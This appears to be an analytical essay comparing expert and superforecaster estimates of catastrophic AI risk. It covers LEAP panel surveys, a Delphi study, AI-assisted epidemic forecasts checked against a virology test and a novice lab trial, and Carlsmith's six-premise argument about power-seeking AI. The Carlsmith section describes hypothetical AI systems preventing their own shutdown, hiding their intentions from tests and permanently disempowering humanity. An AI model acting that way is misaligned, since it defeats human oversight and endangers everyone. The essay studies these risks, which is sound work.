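The Forecasting Research Institute puts new questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, about once a month. The panel includes AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, and the institute compares their answers with those of superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth wave, from May to June 2026, the institute asked about catastrophes in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, the same threshold as in the 2022 tournament.

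The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median probabilities that AI will cause such a catastrophe under two scenarios for AI progress before 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

| Progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
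|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold. With rapid progress, the experts' median probability of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 was 15%. The institute also calculated AI risk as a share of each expert's total risk, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

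The tournament's AI experts had put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, without assuming rapid progress. LEAP's experts gave a slightly lower figure even for the rapid scenario, although AI had improved much faster since 2022 than the tournament's participants expected. This is most likely because the two groups contained different kinds of people. LEAP includes economists and policy researchers, whereas the tournament relied on volunteers, many of whom had links to effective altruism.

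LEAP also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Most forecasters had in mind cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about this event, although in the tournament they had been much less worried than experts about extinction. They evidently expect AI to do serious harm but doubt that it will cause extinction.

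Both groups gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will come by 2031, and a 50% chance that it will come by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough unconditional probability of 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. These forecasts will be easier to check than those for the death of a tenth of humanity, though a single event will provide little evidence about calibration.

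LEAP's question about AGI shows how a summary can change the meaning of a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* says in a heading that most experts expect AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2050. But LEAP asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%, and 2050 was the median date for that agreement if it happened. An expert who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the panel will take ten years to agree would answer 2045.

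The date of 2050 also leaves out the 20% chance that no such agreement comes before 2100. With that chance included, the probability of agreement reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so the overall median falls between those years, perhaps around 2057.

### Twenty-four risks and a broader definition

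*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher figures in a study of 272 experts from 37 countries. The University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published it in June 2026. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated the AI risks within their expertise, from a list of 24, by their severity over the next five years.

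The study assumed first that governments and companies would take no extra measures against AI risks, and then that they would take practical and cost-effective ones. Under the first assumption, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The table shows the mean probabilities for four of them.

| Risk | No extra measures (95% interval) | Practical measures |
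|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |

The intervals show how much the averages might change with another sample of similar experts, but not how far the experts could be from the truth.

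The Delphi study's highest figure is about 60 times the 0.35% that the tournament's AI experts gave for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues attribute the difference to their more lenient definition, which counted any event that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or comparable damage to institutions. The tournament required about 800 million deaths. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's annual output, so a costly cyberattack in which nobody died could count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study.

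The severity scale also treats very different harms as equal. Its examples of institutional damage include authoritarian lock-in (permanent authoritarian rule), which, according to the study, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Experts may also have had different harms in mind when they rated the same risk. A probability of 21% therefore combines the chance of a large financial loss with the chance of a million deaths, and readers cannot work out the chance of a million deaths from the total.

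The definition probably does not explain the whole gap. LEAP's smaller harm event has the same financial threshold as the Delphi definition and a much lower threshold for deaths, yet its experts' answers imply only about a 16% chance by 2031 for all AI-driven events together. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability to dangerous capabilities alone. Part of the gap may come from damage to institutions, which LEAP's question did not count. Part may also come from the choice of experts, since MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes the Delphi group as specialists in AI risk assessment.

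The response format could also have affected the estimates. The experts spread their probabilities over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea what to expect might give each level 20%, and 20% is close to the highest averages in the study. The study reports means, which a few very worried people can raise. It describes its figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warns that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line.

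Combining the 24 figures into one would be a mistake because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and the same disaster would then count twice. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, but risks that include the same disaster are not independent. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers also warn against adding the figures up.

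### Forecasts of progress that can be scored

Survey estimates of extinction risk can't yet be compared with outcomes, but the same respondents also forecast progress in AI, and some of those forecasts can already be checked. One concerns METR's 80% time horizon. This is the length of software task that an AI system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs to do it. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP how long the best time horizon would be by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

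On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, with a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's median and was within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. All three medians will probably prove too low. The forecasters' task was harder because the figure of 1.5 hours did not yet include Mythos, which would soon double it.

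The experts' longer-range forecast looks even more cautious. Their median forecast was that the time horizon would reach eight hours in 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters. To grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the time horizon would have to double about every seven months. To then reach eight hours in 2030, it would have to double only about once every three years. The experts might have good reasons to expect such a slowdown, or they may not have noticed that their two forecasts imply one.

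The AI Impacts surveys offer weaker evidence because most of their forecasts are for future dates. The median forecast for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Forecasts that already use all the available evidence should be about as likely to move later as earlier, so a move 18 years earlier in two and a half years suggests that the 2022 respondents had underestimated the pace of progress.

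Later respondents gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, so researchers have not always underestimated the pace of progress. The order in which they expected AI to master different skills also looks doubtful. The 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems. Within a year of that survey, an AI system had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and gold followed in 2025.

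If experts underestimate the speed of AI progress, LEAP's conditional forecasts indicate how much they should raise their estimates of risk. Suppose a panel member treats the slow and rapid scenarios as the only possibilities and accepts the median forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100, which are 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If she raises her probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, her estimate of the risk rises from 3.6% to 6.8%. METR's measurements can help her judge which scenario is more likely, but they don't test whether the 2% and 10% are correct.

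## Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics and the tests that followed

Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics are conditional, like LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe, but researchers have since measured two of the things the epidemic forecasts depended on: how well AI answers hard virology questions and how much it helps beginners in a laboratory.

### The baseline and the condition

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The 2022 tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was about 8,000 times as many deaths. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

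The participants then considered 13 scenarios in which language models had reached some level of ability by early 2026. In one of them, an AI system matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong. The experts' median forecast for this scenario was 1.5%, five times the baseline, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

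The 1.5% is a conditional forecast, and the baseline should be an average over the cases in which the condition holds and those in which it does not:

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the probability that the condition holds, and r is the risk if it doesn't. Since r can't be negative, p can be at most 20%. If p is 10%, r is about 0.17%. Group medians need not fit the equation exactly, but these two imply that the experts thought the condition unlikely to hold by early 2026. Anyone who accepted both figures and then learned that an AI system had matched the virologists should have raised their estimate to 1.5%.

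The experts also considered a world in which AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. Their median forecast of the risk in that world was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If adopted, these safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

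The experts' median forecast was 1.25% if half of non-experts could make a live virus, and 1.5% if a model did well on a test. The small difference may be chance, but the first scenario seems far more dangerous, so one would expect its median to be much higher. Perhaps the experts treated a high test score as a sign of many other abilities, or perhaps they moved to around 1% whenever a scenario sounded alarming, without distinguishing much between scenarios.

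### The virology test

According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, the test has 322 multiple-choice questions. Its developers wrote them with 57 virologists, many of whom drew on problems from their own experiments. The developers tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer language model, reports that human experts' accuracy on the text-only questions was 21.1%.

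Most participants in the 2025 study did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so. METR (2026) reports that o3 also outperformed 94% of individual virologists on questions in their own specialties. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had also underestimated AI test scores.

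People disagree about how much a high score implies. AI Frontiers considers the test a reasonable proxy for useful skill because its questions resemble problems that virologists face at work. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. Either way, o3's result settled only whether the condition was true, not whether the risk would then be 1.5%.

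### The laboratory trial

A trial in the summer of 2025 tested more directly whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks they attempted tasks modelled on parts of the work of making a virus. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without language models and 77 to use both. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, included o3, and ran without their usual safety filters. The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

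*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey in which 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists forecast the trial's results before learning the outcome. The table shows some of the median forecasts beside the rates the planners assumed when choosing the trial's size.

| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
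|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Trial planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.8** |

Five of the 76 people in the internet group and four of the 77 with language models completed all three tasks. If the true success rate with language models had been 27%, there would have been about a one in a million chance of four or fewer successes. The forecast for the internet group was less clearly wrong, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

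The trial provides much weaker evidence about how the two groups compare. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The forecasters' ratio of about 2.3 is inside this interval, so the trial contradicts their forecast of the success rate far more clearly than their forecast of the ratio.

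The interval is wide because few people in either group succeeded. With a success rate as low as the internet group's, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other measures favoured the models more. On the easiest of the core tasks, 69% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks gave an average improvement of 1.42 times, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62, but the team chose that analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

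Superforecasters predicted the success rates most accurately, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues treat the differences as uncertain. The ranking also depends on the measure. The virologists greatly overestimated what beginners could do with or without AI, but they expected AI to multiply the success rate by only 1.3, whereas the superforecasters expected AI to double it.

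### Why good test scores brought little help

Hong and colleagues suggest that tests like the virology one overstate how much beginners gain, because experts write the questions in technical language and a model only has to answer them. A beginner has to know what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

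A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), attributes more of the failure to the models. It examined participants' notebooks and conversations for one of the core tasks. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the language-model group with choosing the right materials, and only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the practical work. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had a workable plan in their last attempt, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). People who arrived at a workable plan may have been more capable in general, so the rest might not have done as well with better advice.

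Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The trial is good evidence about beginners using mid-2025 models, but weaker evidence about newer models. It provides no direct evidence about trained biologists, who are better at spotting wrong answers.

Forecasters therefore underestimated how soon AI would do well on the virology test and overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. The two surveys had different samples, so the same people may not have made both mistakes. The first error is a reason to raise the estimate of epidemic risk, and the second is a reason to lower it. AI's early success on the test met the condition under which the experts had forecast a 1.5% risk. But o3, the model that met it, was available in the trial and did not lead to more people completing the core tasks. If the experts reached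 1.5% by assuming that a model this good at the test would make beginners competent, their conditional forecast was too high.

### How far the epidemic estimates moved

The trial's 77 forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause an outbreak, deliberately or by accident, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage in 2028. Their median estimate before they knew the trial's results was 0.3%.

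That is surprising, because o3 had already met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. The new question was also slightly broader, since it counted financial damage. The different samples may explain part of the discrepancy. Some respondents may not have known about o3's result or may have thought the virology test unimportant. People asked to imagine an AI system that matches top virologists may also picture something much more powerful than the model that eventually does so. Whatever the reason, a conditional forecast may be a poor guide to what forecasters will believe when the condition comes true.

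Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, having seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Their estimates were lower than the group's from the start, but that gap is small compared with the disagreement within the whole group. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range was much narrower in the second survey.

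The success rate was about a fifth of what the forecasters had expected, but it lowered their median by only a third. They said they would react more strongly to a high success rate. If a repeat of the trial in 2026 found a success rate of 25% with language models and 5% without, their median would rise to 0.7%, and if half of the people with language models succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. This asymmetry is reasonable, because a low success rate with 2025 models cannot rule out better models by 2028, while a high one in 2026 would show that the danger already existed.

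The forecasters did not think such a result was likely. Their median forecast was that 7% of participants using language models would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those figures may be too low if the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found were holding many people back. Repeating the trial could test these forecasts, but a group of 77 people would be too small to reliably distinguish 7% from 11%.

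Neither the virology test nor the trial measures the accuracy of the forecast probabilities of an epidemic. If 2028 passes without one, that will favour the 0.3% estimate over the 1.5% estimate by only about 1.01 to 1. An epidemic would favour the 1.5% estimate by 5 to 1, but it could come from a laboratory accident that had nothing to do with AI. Investigators might also be unable to establish whether people caused it, as with Covid-19.

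### An estimate for lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models the risk of attacks by individuals or very small groups. The model excludes accidents and attacks by states, so its results are not directly comparable with the 0.3% for all human-caused epidemics. Righetti wrote the report at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, and also worked on the laboratory trial.

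The model has six inputs: the number of people with each level of education, the share who could make a virus, the share whom the authorities or other obstacles would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths such an epidemic would cause. Righetti estimated these from past cases, comparable events in other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey.

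He then asked what would change if AI systems passed two thresholds: raising by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and helping people plan an attack. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The table shows Righetti's medians and the reviewers', with 90% ranges in brackets.

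| | Righetti | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Annual probability of an epidemic, baseline | 0.15% (0.02 to 1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01 to 1%) |
| With AI past both thresholds | 1.0% (0.15 to 13%) | 0.6% (0.1 to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, baseline | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) |
| With AI past both thresholds | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The reviewers' medians are within a factor of two of Righetti's, but the ranges are very wide. His upper limit for the probability with AI is about 85 times his lower limit, and his upper limit for expected deaths is about 250 times the lower. The reviewers' ranges are medians of their individual limits, so they show a typical reviewer's uncertainty, not how much the reviewers disagreed.

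The close medians are also less reassuring than agreement between independent studies would be, because the reviewers worked from Righetti's model and had read his estimates. They may have anchored on his numbers and shared any mistake in his choice of steps. Similar models can still lead analysts to vastly different conclusions, as Righetti says happened with Matthew Bunn and John Mueller on nuclear terrorism.

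The median of 2,000 deaths a year is also probably well below the average. If Righetti's range follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for estimates that could be wrong by a large factor, the average is about four times the median, or 8,000 deaths a year. The same calculation raises the 14,000 for the AI scenario to nearly 60,000. Much of the average comes from the worst possibilities, for which there is the least evidence.

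The laboratory trial is most relevant to one of the six inputs, the share of people who could make a virus. The success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with language models than without, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +7. This interval excludes a ten-point increase, so mid-2025 models probably had not passed the first of Righetti's thresholds, although the trial's tasks were simpler than making influenza and the organisers supplied the materials.

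No trial can measure the share of people who would try to cause an epidemic. Righetti estimates it at about three in ten million per year for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, and lower for everyone else. Because the model multiplies its inputs, a tenfold error in these rates would change its estimate of the probability of an epidemic about tenfold.

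## A step-by-step argument for the risk from power-seeking AI

Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems would take power from humanity without the kind of past cases that Righetti could use for some of his model's inputs. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities. Twelve reviewers and a group of superforecasters then gave their own probabilities for the premises, so readers can see which premises they disagree on and by how much.

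### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They understand what gaining power over people would let them do. He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

He worries that such a system would tend to seek power whatever its objective, because power helps with almost any goal. For example, a system trying to raise a company's profits will fail if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. The table gives the premises in plain words, with a deadline of 2070. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

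| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
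| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was least sure about the third premise. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. But developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it actually encounters, and he thought tests would expose many bad systems unless the systems hid their intentions. His 40% for the fifth premise reflects the large difference between $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the loss of all human control. Governments might ban the systems responsible after a disaster of that size. He noted that people have held back from human cloning and, after several accidents, from nuclear power.

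He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. He also called the estimate unstable. It moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and when he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He gave the new figure in notes added to the report but did not explain it there. Earlier, in reply to a reviewer, he had said that he was thinking of changing his probability for the fifth premise, because a world in which AI had already done $1 trillion of damage might be closer to full disempowerment than he had assumed. To reach a total of 10% by changing only that probability, he would have to raise it from 40% to about 78%. Expecting the technology to arrive sooner could not explain the whole revision, since the total is only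 7.9% even if the first premise is certain.

### The reviewers and the superforecasters

Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of the draft, and Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) collects the twelve that reviewers agreed to publish, including two added later. The lowest total probability was 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad. The highest, nearly four million times as large, was more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. The median was about 3%.

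Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract for superforecasters at the company Good Judgment to assess the report. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes the results. The 21 superforecasters first answered alone, then compared and challenged one another's answers online, and gave final forecasts in May 2023. The table compares their medians with the figures from Carlsmith and three of the reviewers, including Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress.

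| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable to build | 65% | 30% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Hard to make safe | 40% | 15% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 30% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
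| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.4%** | **44%** | **0.00002%** | **0.2%** |
| **Stated total** | **5%** | **0.4%** | **65%** | **0.00002%** | **1%** |

The premises about the difficulty of making the systems safe and the chance of disempowerment account for most of the difference between the estimates. Thorstad's total is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and these two premises contribute a factor of 32,000. Kokotajlo's product is about 107 times Garfinkel's. The same two premises contribute a factor of about 16, and the next largest factor, about 2.6, comes from how soon they expect the technology. The reviewers disagreed much less about incentives.

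Superforecasters and Carlsmith agreed more than their totals suggest. The superforecasters' medians for the first four premises multiply to 10%, close to Carlsmith's 14%, so they too took seriously the idea that power-seeking AI could do $1 trillion of damage by 2070. Almost all of the gap between the totals comes from the last two premises, which multiply to 2% for the superforecasters and 38% for Carlsmith. Superforecasters' answers in LEAP and the 2022 tournament, taken together, show the same pattern.

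Carlsmith considers the last premise largely a question of ethics, where a forecasting record helps little. If the superforecasters had accepted his 95% for it, the product of their estimates would have risen from 0.2% to 0.5%.

The superforecasters' results changed his view only slightly. Their written arguments did not persuade him, their record covers much shorter periods, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower estimates than his. But he accepts that he should lower his estimate at least a little, because he would have raised it if their figures had been higher than his. He also suggests that good forecasters may be better mainly at weighing familiar considerations, a skill that might not show in their written arguments.

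### How far the product can move

All six of Carlsmith's probabilities are judgements, whereas an engineer who multiplies the probabilities in a fault tree can check some of them against maintenance records. Moderate changes to the six have a large combined effect. If every premise is 15 percentage points lower, the product falls from 5.1% to 0.8%. If every premise is 15 points higher, with the last capped at 100%, it rises to 18%. These two results differ by a factor of more than 20, even though few people could defend choosing 65% over 50% or 80% for a premise like these.

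The range is this wide because all the changes go in the same direction. If each of the first five figures is wrong by a factor of 1.25, the product is wrong by a factor of about three when all the errors go the same way, but typically by only about 1.6 when their directions are random. Because random errors partly cancel, Carlsmith's range narrowed when he drew values for the premises at random. He warns that this method misses some correlations. A person who trusts governments and companies to handle new technology well will probably give low figures for several premises, and these will compound.

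### The charge that many steps make the answer too low

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, argues that the method biases the answer downwards. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step a probability of around 50%. Six such probabilities multiply to 1.6% and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspects that the number of steps strongly influenced it. He and others call this the multi-stage fallacy.

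The mistake comes from failing to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. In a careless world, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and in a careful one, 10%. Before anything happens, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying those figures gives 12.5% for all three. But if the first step happens, the world is probably careless, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. If that happens too, the chance of the third rises to 89%. The correct chance of all three is therefore 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36%. Treating the steps as independent is the same error as squaring one reactor pump's failure rate to estimate the chance that two pumps sharing a power supply both fail.

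A chain of premises also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. For example, developers might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or release one by accident. Carlsmith agrees that the product of his probabilities is therefore a lower bound, but he doubts that such cases make up more than half of the risk.

Soares adds that the answer can depend on which outcome one breaks into steps. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and work on it competently. Moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% then give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that the result depends mostly on whether humanity needs all three. If it is certain to survive with all three and has an even chance otherwise, the probability of survival rises from 22.5%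 to 61%.

Carlsmith had tried to guard against these problems by restating the argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Multiplying them again gives about 5%. This is a weak check, because he deliberately made the two versions consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps. He also restated the premises as reasons for expecting safety, and got about 95%. Soares objected that the safety version still makes catastrophe depend on several failures all happening, while any single success is enough for survival. Carlsmith replied that he had meant it to counter a different bias, the feeling that a sceptical person should give every claim a low probability.

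His broader reply is that some claims do require many things to be true. The chance that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them is tiny, and an analyst should estimate it by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Stating such a claim as a single premise would hide how much it requires. The analyst has to find the right steps, and if one underlying fact would make several of them likely, that fact should itself be a premise. Carlsmith suggests very rapid AI progress and general incompetence in governments and companies as possible facts of this kind. He sees less reason to expect the technical difficulty of making AI safe to depend on when the technology arrives or how well society responds.

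A few people gave both a product and a direct estimate, which gives a rough measure of the bias. Soares reached 77% with three steps and 69% with six. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his stated total was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, and their direct estimate was 1%. All three differences are in the direction Soares predicts, though each has another possible explanation. Kokotajlo's total may include routes outside the six premises, and the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products. For example, if three people give a pair of steps 50% and 90%, 90% and 50%, and 10% and 10%, the median for each step is 50%. Those medians multiply to 25%, but the median of the three people's products is 45%.

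Even taken at face value, the bias in these cases is a factor of 1.1 to 5. A bias of that size might explain why Carlsmith said 5% rather than 10%, but it cannot explain most of the disagreement between reviewers, since Soares reached 69% and Thorstad reached 0.00002% using the same six premises.

### The charge that a vivid path makes the answer too high

A detailed story can also make an outcome seem more likely than it is. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group about a break in relations together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break in relations together with an invasion can't be more likely than a break in relations.

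Multiplying the steps helps to prevent this error because it makes people count every condition, but the story can still inflate their estimate of each step. A reader who has just read several pages on why companies might release dangerous systems can easily picture it happening, and may spend less time picturing the many ways it might not. If the true probability of each of six steps is 50% and the story raises the reader's estimate to 60%, the product triples, from 1.6% to 4.7%.

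Carlsmith shared part of this worry. He wrote that the whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are usually wrong, often in ways nobody discussing them had considered. He added that the people he talked to most about AI were mostly already concerned about it, and that he had chosen to work on the subject because he was concerned too. He tried to allow for both doubts in his probabilities but said this was difficult.

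The two biases push in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either well enough on questions like these to say which is larger. A person who corrects for only one may end up further from the truth.

### What the separate premises reveal

The breakdown is more useful for comparing people's reasons than for producing a total. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both gave totals of about 2%, but for very different reasons. Wallace gave a 10% chance that anyone could build APS systems by 2070, but a 95% chance that such systems would do $1 trillion of damage if the first three premises held. The engineer put the same two probabilities at 90% and 10%.

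Suppose both now learn that APS systems are certain to arrive before 2070 and leave their other estimates unchanged. Wallace's estimate rises to about 17%, but the engineer's only from 2.3% to 2.5%. A reader could not predict this difference from their totals alone. Researchers can also collect evidence on one premise at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) organises its claims in a similar way and adds the condition that an AI system knows whether it is in training or in use.

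Some of the disagreement may still be about what "permanent disempowerment" means. Garfinkel (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, found it hard to put a probability on it because he could not tell which outcomes would count. He asked, for example, whether a world dominated by computer emulations of human minds would count. Carlsmith replied that the answer depends on whether the emulations are human and on how far people had intended the change. He considered it an edge case if the emulations took over through a series of voluntary trades but most people, on reflection, would not have wanted that result. If one person gives this premise 5% and another gives it 40%, they may expect different futures, or they may disagree about whether the same future counts as disempowerment.

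Soares and Carlsmith disagreed more substantively about the same premise. Soares thinks that an AI system able to do $1 trillion of damage would usually be able to kill everyone, so smaller disasters that serve as warnings will be rare. He also expects governments to waste any warning they get, and points out that Covid-19 did not lead them to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith thinks that an AI system that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it would lead to research bans and intense international cooperation.

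A disaster of that kind would test their predictions about governments. But if none happens, it will be hard to tell who is right, because Soares expects few such warnings and the superforecasters think $1 trillion of damage is unlikely.

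## Risk models of AI-aided cyberattack and language models as expert panels

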